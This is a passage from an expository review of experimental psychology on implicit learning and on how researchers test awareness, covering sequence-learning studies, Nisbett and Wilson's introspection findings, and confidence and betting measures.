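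Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling a system but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk aloud while they worked, although talking aloud without instruction made no difference.

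This may be weaker evidence than it looks for two separate bodies of knowledge, one for acting and one for answering, because the questions asked people to predict the next output, which they didn't need to do to run the factory. A manager might just remember that 900 workers is a good choice when output is 9,000 tons. If the questionnaire asks what happens when 900 workers follow an output of 6,000, she may not know that the answer is 12,000, because she has rarely been in that situation.

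Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer questions about it less accurately. Buchner and colleagues suggested that these people see less of the system because they stay near the target. In their test of 38 students, they found that, in the second half of practice, those who had experienced more kinds of transition spent less time on target (a correlation of −.40) but answered more questions correctly (.37). Students were right on 56% of the questions about transitions they had experienced and 39% of the others.

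A second experiment only partly supported this explanation, and showed that seeing more of a system doesn't necessarily give people more to report. Students whose target kept changing saw more kinds of transition than students with a constant target (an average of 39.5 compared with 31.1), but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 compared with 9.7).

### Explanations that lag behind performance

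In 1989 Stanley, Mathews and two colleagues tracked when people became able to explain what they were doing. Learners gave instructions after every ten trials. As in Mathews's grammar experiment, other people tried to follow these instructions. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold*, report that a learner's performance could improve suddenly without her instructions becoming more useful. Her instructions began to help other people only about four blocks, or 40 trials, after the improvement.

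So people could use their knowledge well before they could explain it usefully to someone else. The knowledge may have been unconscious at first and become conscious later. Or the learners may have started with memories of particular situations and needed more time to find advice that would work in general.

Later experiments give the second explanation some support. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas asked people how many workers they would hire in various situations. People did better when the situation and target were the same as in their own practice. Dienes and Fahey found that people did best in situations they had already handled successfully and were at chance in new ones. A learner who remembers to hire 800 workers when output is 7,000 tons can do well whenever that situation comes up, but passing this on won't help a partner whose output is 3,000 tons.

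In some tasks, reports don't lag behind performance. Perruchet and Amorim (1992), in *Conscious knowledge and changes in performance in sequence learning*, found that people who practiced a repeating sequence of key presses could reliably recall and recognize parts of it, and argued against a dissociation between conscious knowledge and performance.

### Two accounts of how knowledge becomes reportable

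Cleeremans and Jiménez proposed in 2002 that knowledge becomes available to consciousness gradually, as the quality of its representation improves. A representation here is a pattern of activity in the brain that carries the knowledge. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021), in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, list the three properties that matter in this account:

- Stability is how long the pattern can last.
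- Strength is how active it is and how many processing units take part.
- Distinctiveness is how little it overlaps with other patterns.

A poor representation of a sequence may be enough to speed up a key press. With practice, the representation may become good enough for the person to control how she uses it and to describe it. Cleeremans later added a second learning system that tracks changes in the first, so that a person gradually learns that she knows something.

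Peter Frensch, Hilde Haider and their colleagues proposed a less direct route, the unexpected-event hypothesis. In their account, practice improves performance until a person notices something odd about her own behavior, such as pressing the right key before the target appears. Esser and Haider (2017), in *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, explain that she may then search for the cause and discover the sequence. She learns it afresh, as conscious knowledge, and has no direct access to the implicit knowledge that made her faster. If she finds a more obvious explanation for the early key press, she may stop searching and never discover the sequence.

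Both accounts can explain why people report more after longer practice, since better performance also gives them more to be surprised by. But if two groups practice the same amount and one has a more surprising experience, only the unexpected-event hypothesis predicts that this group will report more. The accounts also differ when a new sequence replaces the practiced one. A strong representation of the old sequence shouldn't help anyone report the new one, but the disruption could prompt a search that uncovers it.

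### Does surprise help people find the pattern?

People who can report a sequence often show a sudden drop in reaction times during training. In one study, everyone whom researchers interrupted immediately after such a drop could name the regularity, however long they had practiced. This is consistent with sudden discovery, but as Esser and colleagues acknowledge, a representation could also improve gradually and become reportable only when it passes some threshold.

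Experiments that hold practice constant are more informative. Esser and Haider gave two groups the same number of regular and irregular trials, either mixed together or in separate short runs. More people discovered the sequence when the trials came in runs, which made changes in how easy the task was more noticeable. In *Conflicts between expected and actually performed behavior lead to verbal report*, Haider and Frensch (2009) had a computer generate correct responses that seemed to come too early. This also led more people to discover the regularity. In another experiment, early responses did not have this effect when people had a simpler explanation for them, such as a lapse of attention.

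In *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012) tested the two accounts against each other with 252 people. Participants matched colors by pressing one of six keys, and in the final 180 trials the correct keys always followed a repeating sequence of six. The groups differed in what they practiced during the preceding 300 trials. For two groups, the researchers also shortened some pauses between trials near the end to make the task feel unexpectedly fast. People counted as able to report the final sequence if they could give at least four positions in a row.

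| First 300 trials | Final 180 trials | Could report the final sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sequence | 20.3% |
| Random | Sequence, some short pauses | 21.6% |
| Sequence | Same sequence | 30.4% |
| Sequence | Same sequence, some short pauses | 35.7% |
| Sequence | New sequence | 38.6% |

The first and last groups had practiced the final sequence equally, so that practice can't explain why nearly twice as many people in the last group could report it. But some people in the last group had already discovered the earlier sequence, and all of those people went on to report the new one, perhaps because they knew there was something to look for.

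Schwager and colleagues therefore left out people who had discovered a sequence before the final trials. About a quarter of the remaining participants who switched to a new sequence discovered it, compared with 11.4% of those who continued with the same sequence. The graded account predicts the reverse, because those who continued had more practice with their sequence. But the difference fell just short of significance (p = .055), even in a one-tailed test.

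People who switched were also significantly more likely to discover their new sequence than beginners were to discover one in their first 180 trials. Schwager and colleagues attribute this to the switch. But the people who switched had already done the task 300 times, which may have left them more attention for noticing patterns. People who had practiced with random trials also did better than beginners, which fits either explanation.

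The shortened pauses had no significant effect, although they were the most direct attempt to cause surprise. They may not have been surprising enough. In a pilot test, people said the pace had sped up after only 51% of the changes later used in the study, and after 32% of comparable trials with no change.

These results make it unlikely that the strength of knowledge alone determines what people can report, at least after short training. They support the unexpected-event hypothesis less firmly, because nobody has shown directly that changing the sequence works by making people notice their own slower responses. Much of the evidence also comes from researchers who developed the hypothesis. Stronger knowledge could still matter indirectly, and Haider and Frensch's early responses had a larger effect late in training.

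Scott and Dienes combine parts of both accounts. They suggest that people learn gradually that they can trust their judgments, but have to test hypotheses to find out what the judgments are based on. On this view, a person could become confident long before she could explain why.

### Using a structure without reporting it

People's knowledge can also change in ways that affect new learning without becoming reportable. In *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, Garber and Fiser (2025) showed people scenes of abstract black shapes on a grid. The shapes always came in fixed pairs, but nothing separated one pair from the next, so people could learn the pairs only from which shapes kept appearing together.

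In the first phase, half of the participants saw only horizontal pairs of shapes and the other half saw only vertical pairs. After a break, everyone saw new shapes in both horizontal and vertical pairs, then chose between real pairs and false ones made by recombining the shapes. Anything people had learned about orientation in the first phase might help or hinder them in learning the new pairs.

At the end, Garber and Fiser asked open questions about what people had noticed. They classed anyone who mentioned recurring pairs or patterns as an explicit learner and left out the few who also reported the common orientation. The table shows how often each group chose the real pair in the second set of shapes, where guessing would give 50%.

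| Break between phases | Learners | Same orientation as before | New orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 34 explicit | 67.6% | 58.1% |
| 2 minutes | 192 implicit | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| 12 hours, overnight | 21 explicit | 66.7% | 51.2% |
| 12 hours, overnight | 140 implicit | 58.8% | 46.8% |
| 12 hours, daytime | 20 explicit | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| 12 hours, daytime | 150 implicit | 51.8% | 52.8% |
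| 24 hours, with a night's sleep | 23 explicit | 80.4% | 69.6% |
| 24 hours, with a night's sleep | 145 implicit | 59.1% | 48.1% |

After two minutes, explicit learners seemed to apply the orientation to the new shapes, while implicit learners learned only the pairs with the new orientation. Garber and Fiser suggest that the implicit learners' memories of the earlier pairs interfered with learning similar ones. After a night's sleep, implicit learners showed the same pattern as explicit learners. A day awake did not have this effect, and the 24-hour experiment makes it unlikely that the time of testing explains the difference.

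The explicit learners had also learned more in the first phase (67.9% correct, compared with 55.0%). But when Garber and Fiser compared them with implicit learners who had done equally well, the contrast after a short break remained. In a further experiment, the researchers told 36 people in advance that the shapes came in pairs. They chose correctly 72.9% of the time for the old orientation and 52.8% for the new one, which suggests that knowing about the pairs can produce the pattern.

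However, even the explicit learners had not reported the pairs' orientation, which seemed to help them. Knowing that there were pairs may have helped them use it. Sleep doesn't seem to have made people more aware of the pairs either. About 13% of the people in the table were explicit learners after the 12-hour night, compared with 15% after the two-minute break. Better use of a structure is therefore weak evidence that people can report it.

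In the first experiment, the difference between the two orientations was not significant among the 34 explicit learners alone, though it was when the researchers combined several experiments. They also used only the first eight test trials with the new shapes, which they decided after seeing that people's later answers depended on their earlier ones. Because the questions came at the end, nobody knows when the explicit learners first noticed the pairs.

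### Which conditions favor report?

There is fairly good evidence that people can report simple or salient structure more easily. In 1988 Berry and Broadbent compared two versions of a task in which people tried to control a simulated person's behavior. In the salient version, the simulated person's response depended on what the participant had just entered, and in the other it depended on the entry before that. Participants could answer questions about the salient relationship but had difficulty with the delayed one. Dienes and Fahey also found that people who had practiced the salient version could respond correctly in new situations, which suggests that they had learned something general enough to explain.

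It is less certain that time to think helps. In *The neural correlates of implicit and explicit sequence learning*, Destrebecqz, Peigneux and colleagues credit the pause before each target with promoting explicit learning. But the pause also lets people press the key too early, and Haider and Frensch found more reportable knowledge when people could do this. The pause may therefore help by surprising people as well as by giving them time to think.

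Telling people to search for a rule can help or hurt, depending on the rule. In Berry and Broadbent's 1988 experiments, the instruction improved control of the salient version of the task but worsened control of the other version. Because these results measure what people could do, they are only indirect evidence about what people could report. *Implicit and explicit contributions to statistical learning* (Batterink, Reber and colleagues, 2015) compared intentional and incidental learning of nonsense words in a continuous stream of speech. The instructions made no significant difference to recognition, confidence or reaction times, but with only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

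## What makes a test of awareness adequate?

An awareness test should cover the knowledge that people actually use, detect whatever part of it is conscious, and take place before they forget it. Researchers can meet these requirements reasonably well, but it is much harder to ensure that unconscious knowledge doesn't help people pass the test.

### Asking about the right knowledge

A test fails Shanks and St. John's information criterion if it asks about the wrong knowledge, as happened in several experiments from the 1950s. Researchers asked people to say any words they liked and murmured "umhmm" after each plural noun. People began to say more plurals but apparently could not report what had earned the approval. In 1961 Dulany found that they believed the experimenter wanted them to keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who heard "umhmm" after "emeralds" might go on to "rubies", which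 is also plural. This belief was wrong, but it led people to say more plurals, and they were fully aware of holding it.

People may also learn something simpler than researchers suppose. In 1989 Willingham and colleagues trained people on the repeating sequence DBCACBDCBA, where each letter stands for a screen position. People who reported no sequence still sped up more than a group that saw random positions. But the target appeared at B and C three times each in every ten trials, and at A and D only twice each. Shanks and colleagues later gave a control group an irregular series with the same frequencies. People who practiced the real sequence but reported no knowledge of it did not improve significantly more than this group. They had probably learned which positions were more common, which nobody had asked them about.

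### Bringing out what people know

People can fail to recall the right knowledge even when asked about it. Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion therefore requires an awareness test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. If the test misses some, people may have used that knowledge in the task without showing it on the test.

Lewicki and colleagues' 1987 experiment, which preceded their study with groups of five trials, failed both criteria. The target moved among four quadrants in sets of seven trials, and its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. Over thousands of these sets, people became faster on the seventh trial, then slowed down when the rules changed. None of them could report even one complete combination of the four positions and the resulting position on trial 7. But they didn't need to know one to become faster. For example, after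 the target appeared in quadrant A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C.

The interview also removed most of the cues that could have helped people remember, such as the screen, the keys and a fresh memory of the last few positions. Memory research suggests that such cues matter a great deal. Nelson (1978) found that a recognition test detected learned items that people had failed to recall, while a recall test did not detect items that they had failed to recognize.

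Proving that a test detects all of a learner's conscious knowledge is probably impossible. As a more practical standard, Shanks and St. John propose that the awareness test should bring out at least as much conscious knowledge as the performance task does. Researchers can aim for this by making the test and the task as similar as possible and changing only the instructions.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe how a better test can reveal what experts know about their own decisions. When people say how much weight they give to each piece of information, their answers often match their decisions poorly. Harries and colleagues had doctors make prescription decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, the doctors saw 12 bar charts, each showing the weights that one doctor's decisions implied, and picked the three they thought were most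 like their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### Asking soon enough

Newell and Shanks adopt both criteria and call the first "relevance". They add that researchers should test awareness during the task or as soon as possible afterward, and that outside influences, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers.

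A 2003 study by Evans and colleagues shows why timing matters. People predicted job candidates' suitability from scores on several ability tests, with feedback for 80 to 100 trials. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback before rating how relevant each ability test had been. In one experiment, changes to the task strongly affected the accuracy of people's predictions but not their ratings, and Evans and colleagues concluded that the learning was largely implicit. But each session included three such tasks, all of which labelled the ability tests A to F. A participant might have known that C mattered in the first task and later confused it with C in the second.

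Asking people during learning creates a different problem, because the question can make them notice what they would otherwise miss. In a 1990 study, Baeyens and colleagues repeatedly showed neutral pictures followed by pictures that people liked, disliked or felt neutral about. On a later recognition test, people seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings. This rose to 77% when the researchers had also asked them, during learning, what kind of picture they expected next.

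The same worry applies to the trial-by-trial ratings that Lagnado and colleagues collected in the weather prediction task. Newell and Shanks point out that people predicted equally well in a further experiment without the ratings. This suggests that the ratings did not change people's strategies, but they could still have made people more aware of what they were doing without making them more accurate.

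A less pointed question can reduce the problem. In a 1992 experiment described by Shanks and St. John, Lovibond showed people two pictures, one of which signaled an electric shock. People continuously moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock, which did not direct their attention to either picture. Some gave no sign, with the pointer or in a later interview, that they connected one picture with the shock, and their skin response to that picture was no stronger than to the other. A stronger response would have been good evidence of unconscious learning, so the criteria don't make such evidence impossible to find.

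### When a feeling is enough to pass

Making a test more sensitive also makes it easier to pass without conscious knowledge. Reber raised this objection to the experiment in which people marked the letters that decided their judgments. It applies equally to recognition tests, which people can pass because something feels familiar.

Researchers who treat success on a test of awareness as proof of conscious knowledge must assume that only conscious knowledge affects performance. The psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle called this the exclusiveness assumption. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the conscious knowledge. A test could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

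Open-ended reports miss much of what people know, but more sensitive tests may also pick up unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John argue that this is mainly a problem for defenders of unconscious learning. If defenders reject the sensitive tests as contaminated, they have to rely on verbal reports, which can't show that the missing knowledge was unconscious rather than merely unreported. But critics of unconscious learning face a problem too, because success on a contaminated test doesn't show that the knowledge was conscious.

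### Comparing two matched tests

In 1988, Reingold and Merikle suggested avoiding the dilemma by giving people two tests that differ only in their instructions. In the direct test, researchers ask about the knowledge of interest, such as which of two letter strings a person has seen before. In the indirect test, they show the same strings but ask something else, such as which one the person prefers.

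The method relies on a weaker assumption, that conscious knowledge helps at least as much when people are told to use it. If people nevertheless do better on the indirect test, conscious knowledge can't explain the difference. To see why, suppose that each score above chance is the sum of a conscious contribution, C, and an unconscious one, U:

Direct = C₁ + U₁

Indirect = C₂ + U₂

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives:

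U₂ = (Indirect − Direct) + (C₁ − C₂) + U₁

By assumption, C₁ is at least as large as C₂, and U₁ can't be negative, so the unconscious contribution to the indirect test must be at least as large as the indirect score minus the direct score. If people choose the old string 55% of the time when asked which one they have seen and 62% when asked which one they prefer, at least 7 of the 12 points above chance on the preference test are unconscious. This holds even if a feeling of familiarity also helped them on the direct test.

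*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1975 experiment by W. R. Wilson in which people heard sequences of tones in one ear while following a voice in the other. Afterward they said they had heard no tones, and they could not tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones better.

The two tests must match closely for such a result to count. A rating of liking, for example, can register a slight difference that a choice between "old" and "new" would miss. The assumption about conscious knowledge can also fail. A person asked what she recognizes may wait for a clear memory and ignore a faint impression, but follow the same impression when asked what she likes. The result also would not show that the original learning was unconscious, since she might have noticed the tones briefly and forgotten them.

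The method can also provide evidence for unconscious knowledge, but not against it. People who do equally well on both tests, or better on the direct one, may still have unconscious knowledge that the comparison can't detect.

### Can a test count only when it fails?

Some researchers treat failure on an awareness test as evidence of unconscious learning but attribute success to intuition. Vicente-Conesa, Giménez-Fernández, Miguel Vadillo and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious*.

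In one set of experiments, people searched for an odd shape among eight, while a shape in a different color sometimes distracted them. When this distractor was present, it appeared in one location 65% of the time. In the first experiment, people responded 80 milliseconds faster when the distractor was there than when it was elsewhere. Asked afterward where it had appeared most often, 58% of the 79 participants chose the right location, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Across three experiments, people who missed the location still tended to choose one near it. Someone who thought the distractor usually appeared in the top half of the screen could have ignored it fairly well without knowing its exact location.

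Vicente-Conesa and colleagues admit that people could have passed the test by following a gut feeling. But earlier studies had concluded that this learning was unconscious mainly because people did badly on such tests. If doing well is also compatible with unconscious learning, no result on the test can count against that conclusion.

Treating passing and failing differently is partly defensible. If conscious and unconscious knowledge can both help people pass, failing a sensitive enough test suggests that they lacked conscious knowledge, while passing leaves the question open. But defenders would have to explain why the unconscious knowledge that guided people's search didn't help them on the test. They would also have to show that the test was sensitive enough, which is often disputed.

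People's answers were also much less impressive than their search times. In the third experiment, they estimated that only about 15–20% of the distractors had appeared in the favored location. This comparison is misleading as evidence that the learning was mostly unconscious, because the effect on search times is an average over hundreds of trials and is small and unreliable on any one of them.

Vicente-Conesa and colleagues prefer experiments that change what people are aware of and measure whether their performance changes too. Two earlier studies of the same task did this, and the results favor unconscious learning. In one, telling people on every trial where the distractor was likely to appear did not help them ignore it. In the other, asking people to keep track of the distractor improved their answers on the awareness test but not their search.

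Conditioning experiments suggest the opposite. Shanks and St. John describe one in which people learned that a shock followed one signal but not another. When the researchers told them the relationship would reverse, their skin responses reversed on the next trial.

### Correct reports without access

A learner can also correctly describe an influence on her behavior without having observed it in herself, because some influences are easy to guess. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain their judgments by considering what would plausibly cause them.

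In one experiment, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

This shows that people can miss an influence, but it doesn't show where their explanations come from. To find out, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application and judge the applicant. They varied whether the file included each of five factors, such as excellent grades or a spilled cup of coffee, so they could measure how each one affected the judgments. The readers then said how much each factor had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the file estimated how each factor would influence them. The table shows how closely these answers corresponded.

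| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation between readers' and observers' answers | Correlation between readers' answers and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likable | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible | .77 | .11 |
| How intelligent | .99 | .94 |

Readers were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose estimates correlated .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Greater accuracy could be evidence of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack.

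Critics have objected to both studies. Newell and Shanks, drawing on an earlier critique by Smith and Miller, think that the question about position failed the information criterion. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she will choose the rightmost pair. She decided by comparing quality, as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order. To show that she didn't know how she had chosen, the researchers would have had to ask about these comparisons.

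She still didn't know that the order had affected her choice, so the disagreement is partly about what she should be able to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise distinguishes knowing how one made a decision from knowing what caused the process to go that way, and argues that skeptics have confused the two.

The comparison with observers has weaknesses too. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five factors, so a value of .14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.85 to .91. Averages can also hide self-knowledge that differs from person to person. If good looks influenced some readers and not others, and each reader knew which group she was in, their average report could still match an observer's guess.

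Agreement with observers doesn't show that people are guessing either. A woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining will give the same reason as a stranger watching her, but she may not have had to infer it as the stranger did. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that using this agreement as evidence confounds the test of access.

Outperforming observers is more informative, but only if the observers have the same evidence as the participants. Nisbett and Bellows's readers had seen the whole file, while the observers had seen only brief descriptions, so even a clear advantage for the readers might have come from the extra detail. Newell and Shanks say that later studies found that people predicted their own responses better than observers could, and they consider Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion far too strong.

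Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people could never be accurate. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they acknowledged that some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways and reported how they had decided. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the reports. Morris describes the findings as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose.

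Even an accurate report may describe knowledge that played no part in the decision. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed, but skepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted*, point out that people can know what influenced them without having been conscious of it when they decided. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell concede that people may construct such knowledge afterward, and that even a report made at the time of a decision may not describe its cause. They suggest checking, for example, whether people's reports predict their choices better than their emotional reactions do.

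## Should awareness be judged from performance or from the learner's own report?

Researchers need both, because the two kinds of evidence answer different questions. Objective measures are tests, such as recognition tests, that check whether answers are above chance, and they show whether people can use their knowledge when asked about it directly. Subjective measures rely on learners' reports about their own knowledge, such as how confident they are, and show whether they know that they know. People who judge letter strings often beat chance on answers they call guesses. Some of this apparent lack of awareness is caution about claiming knowledge, but probably not all of it.

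### The case for each side

Objective measures don't depend on what people are willing to say. Suppose two participants have the same faint feeling that MXVT looks wrong. One says she is fairly sure that it is illegal. The other dislikes claiming knowledge she can't defend, so she says she is guessing. A researcher who relies on their reports will credit just the first with conscious knowledge, although the two women differ only in how much evidence they want before claiming to know something. Psychologists call this the criterion problem. If both have to choose between MXVT and a legal string, the feeling can help them equally.

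Blindsight best illustrates the case for subjective measures. Some people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but can tell which way an object there is moving when forced to choose. A researcher who went by performance alone would have to conclude that they consciously see the object. Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, explain what is missing by appealing to David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought about being in it. On this view, a participant consciously knows that a string is legal only if she also thinks something like "I know that this string is legal". The most direct way to find out is to ask her whether she knows or is guessing.

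Dienes and Berry added a practical argument, using two terms from research on perception. The objective threshold is the level below which people perform at chance, and the subjective threshold is the level below which they only believe that they do. Dienes and Berry accepted that much of what people learn about a grammar is above the objective threshold, since people can use it to mark the letters that decide a judgment. But they thought the subjective threshold might separate two kinds of knowledge that behave differently, for example because one transfers less well to new tasks. If so, it would be worth measuring even if nobody could agree on a definition of consciousness. In 1997 they conceded that there was not yet convincing evidence for such a separation.

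### Two criteria based on confidence

In *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995) set out two ways to use confidence ratings.

To apply the guessing criterion, researchers look only at the answers that people call guesses. If these are right more often than chance, people have knowledge they are unaware of having.

Researchers apply the zero-correlation criterion by comparing learners' confidence with their accuracy. People who can tell when they know something should be more confident when they are right. If confidence and accuracy are unrelated, people can't tell their knowledge from their guesses, which suggests that the knowledge is unconscious.

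The made-up results below come from a participant who judged 100 strings, half of them legal.

| What she said | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm guessing" | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| "I'm fairly sure" | 45 | 15 | 75% |

Her guesses were right 60% of the time, so the guessing criterion suggests some unconscious knowledge. She was more accurate when she was fairly sure, so by the zero-correlation criterion she also has some conscious knowledge. She may have both kinds, which is the typical finding in grammar experiments, according to Dienes and Scott. If she had been right on only 36 of the 60 answers she was fairly sure of, her accuracy would have been 60% whether she was guessing or fairly sure, and the zero-correlation criterion would have suggested that her knowledge was unconscious.

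One learner rarely gives enough answers to apply either criterion. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 24 out of 40 right about one time in seven. A real link between confidence and accuracy can also be missed when there are few answers.

### Knowing that a string is legal and knowing why

A speaker can be sure that "a red big ball" is wrong without being able to say why. Her confidence matches her accuracy very well, so by either criterion her knowledge would look entirely conscious. Dienes and Scott therefore distinguish judgment knowledge, which is knowing whether a string is legal (for example, that MXVT is illegal), from structural knowledge, which is knowing what makes it so (in this case, that M is never followed by X).

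To separate the two, they asked people to choose the basis of each judgment from a fixed list. The list included knowledge from before the experiment, which people almost never chose.

| Answer | What it means | Aware that she knows? | Aware of why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | She could just as well have flipped a coin | No | No |
| Intuition | She has some confidence but no idea why | Yes | No |
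| Memory | She remembers the string, or part of it, from the study phase | Yes | At least partly |
| Rules | She used a rule that she could state if asked | Yes | At least partly |

Guesses and intuitions are evidence of unconscious structural knowledge only if they are right more often than chance. In the first experiment, 25 volunteers each studied strings from one of two grammars and then judged a mixture of strings from both. The strings that were legal for one group were illegal for the other, so a general liking for certain strings could not raise the average above 50%. The volunteers attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition. These answers were right about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for answers they attributed to memory or rules, and the guesses alone also beat chance.

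People might have ticked these options carelessly, so Dienes and Scott checked whether the answers were related to how often people repeated their mistakes. Reber had predicted that conscious knowledge would make people repeat mistakes, because a person who applies a wrong rule to the same string twice will be wrong twice. Repeated mistakes were more common when people cited memory or rules than when they chose the other options, although only ten participants had given enough answers of both kinds to compare.

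The second experiment, with 80 people, was a better check. Half tried to find the rules while they studied, and half memorized the strings. In each group, half also had to call out random numbers in time with a metronome. Average accuracy was between 63% and 69% in all four conditions, with no significant differences. But calling out numbers halved the share of answers that people attributed to rules, from 31% to 15% among those searching for rules and from 22% to 11% among those memorizing. Among the searchers, it also made answers based on memory or rules less accurate. It had no significant effect on the accuracy of guesses and intuitions.

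These results make it unlikely that people chose their answers at random, but they don't show that people correctly distinguished "intuition" from "memory". Someone who vaguely remembers that MX never came up might choose "intuition" because she can't say what bothers her. Some participants also used "guess" loosely. Their average confidence in their guesses was 56%, although the instructions had defined a guess as no better than a coin flip. Dienes and Scott therefore looked separately at guesses that people had rated at exactly 50%, and these were still right 57% of the time.

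Conclusions about awareness can depend on which answers researchers compare. In *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people who had learned a visual rhythm whether their answers came from guessing, intuition, rules or memory. Guesses beat chance but intuitions did not, which is odd if an intuition is knowledge that a person has some confidence in. Because guesses made up 24% of the correct answers and rules only 9%, Weng and colleagues concluded that the knowledge was mostly implicit. But this comparison left out memory, which people chose on 31% of trials and which Dienes and Scott count as a sign of conscious knowledge. The evidence on whether the memory answers beat chance was inconclusive.

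People can also be conscious of knowledge that they can't put into words. Rebuschat and Williams (2012), in *Implicit and explicit knowledge in second language acquisition*, trained adults on an artificial language without asking them to learn its rules, then collected grammaticality judgments and subjective measures of awareness. Some of what the adults learned appeared to be unconscious, but some of them also had conscious knowledge that they couldn't verbalize, and those who did judged sentences more accurately.

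### When caution looks like guessing

The guessing criterion depends on people saying "I'm guessing" only when they think they know nothing. Suppose the participant in the earlier table had no idea about 24 of her 40 "guesses" and got 12 of them right. For each of the other 16, she had a weak hunch that she didn't think worth mentioning, and she got 12 of those right. That makes 24 correct answers out of 40, but all of her apparent unconscious knowledge would come from hunches she was aware of. If she had reported them, the table would look like this.

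| What she said | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm guessing" | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| "I'm at least a little sure" | 57 | 19 | 75% |

The rating scale can also hide awareness. In *Subjective measures of awareness and implicit cognition*, Tunney and Shanks (2003) ran four grammar experiments, three of which tested people with new letters. When people rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, which suggested implicit learning. When they could answer only "high" or "low", confidence was related to accuracy. People may be able to sense whether they know something but not whether they are 60% or 70% sure, in which case the finer scale mostly adds noise.

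In 2005 Tunney reported a similar result with a version of Vokey and Brooks's experiment. Two-point ratings were related both to whether a string was legal and to how similar it was to the study strings, while ratings on the fine scale were related only to the first. Tunney suggested that people may be conscious of everything they learn in these experiments. The result doesn't require that conclusion, because a link between confidence and similarity doesn't show that people know similarity influences them. It also isn't settled that two-point scales are better. Dienes later compared a variety of scales in grammar experiments and found little difference between them.

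Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed in 2007 that researchers should have people bet on their answers instead of asking how confident they are. A participant bets one or two pounds, wins that amount if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. This gives her a reason to use whatever she knows. In Persaud's grammar experiment, people scored above chance even when they bet low, and did better when they bet high.

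However, a low bet doesn't necessarily mean that a person thinks she is guessing. If she believes she is right with probability p, a bet of w pounds will win her this much on average:

Expected gain = pw − (1 − p)w = (2p − 1)w

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so anyone with any confidence at all should bet two pounds. But many people mind losing more than they enjoy winning. If a lost pound feels twice as bad as a won pound feels good, the value of the bet becomes:

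Felt value = pw − 2(1 − p)w = (3p − 2)w

Now the high bet is attractive only if p is above two-thirds. A person who is 60% sure will bet low, and by the guessing criterion, her correct answers will count as unconscious knowledge.

*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) tested whether people's attitude to risk affects how aware they seem when awareness is measured by betting. Forty students judged strings and bet one or two sweets on each answer, while another 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The students were also asked how much they would pay for a lottery ticket, as a measure of their attitude to risk. Among the bettors, those who were more averse to risk appeared to have less conscious knowledge (a correlation of .52). There was no significant relationship among those who gave verbal ratings, though only 20 of them had answered the lottery questions.

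A third group of 30 students used a method that Dienes and Seth call no-loss gambling. After judging a string, each student drew one of two shuffled, face-down cards, one of which was worth a sweet. To try to win a sweet, they then bet on either the card or their own judgment. They could not lose anything, and the researchers told them to choose the card if they had no preference.

| Method | Share of low-confidence answers | Difference in accuracy between high and low confidence |
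|---|---|---|
| Betting one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Saying "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Betting on the card or the judgment | 28% | 17 points |

Ordinary betting made people the most cautious and identified their correct answers no better than a verbal rating did. Betting real money doesn't seem to help, because accuracy differed by only 8 points in Persaud's grammar experiment.

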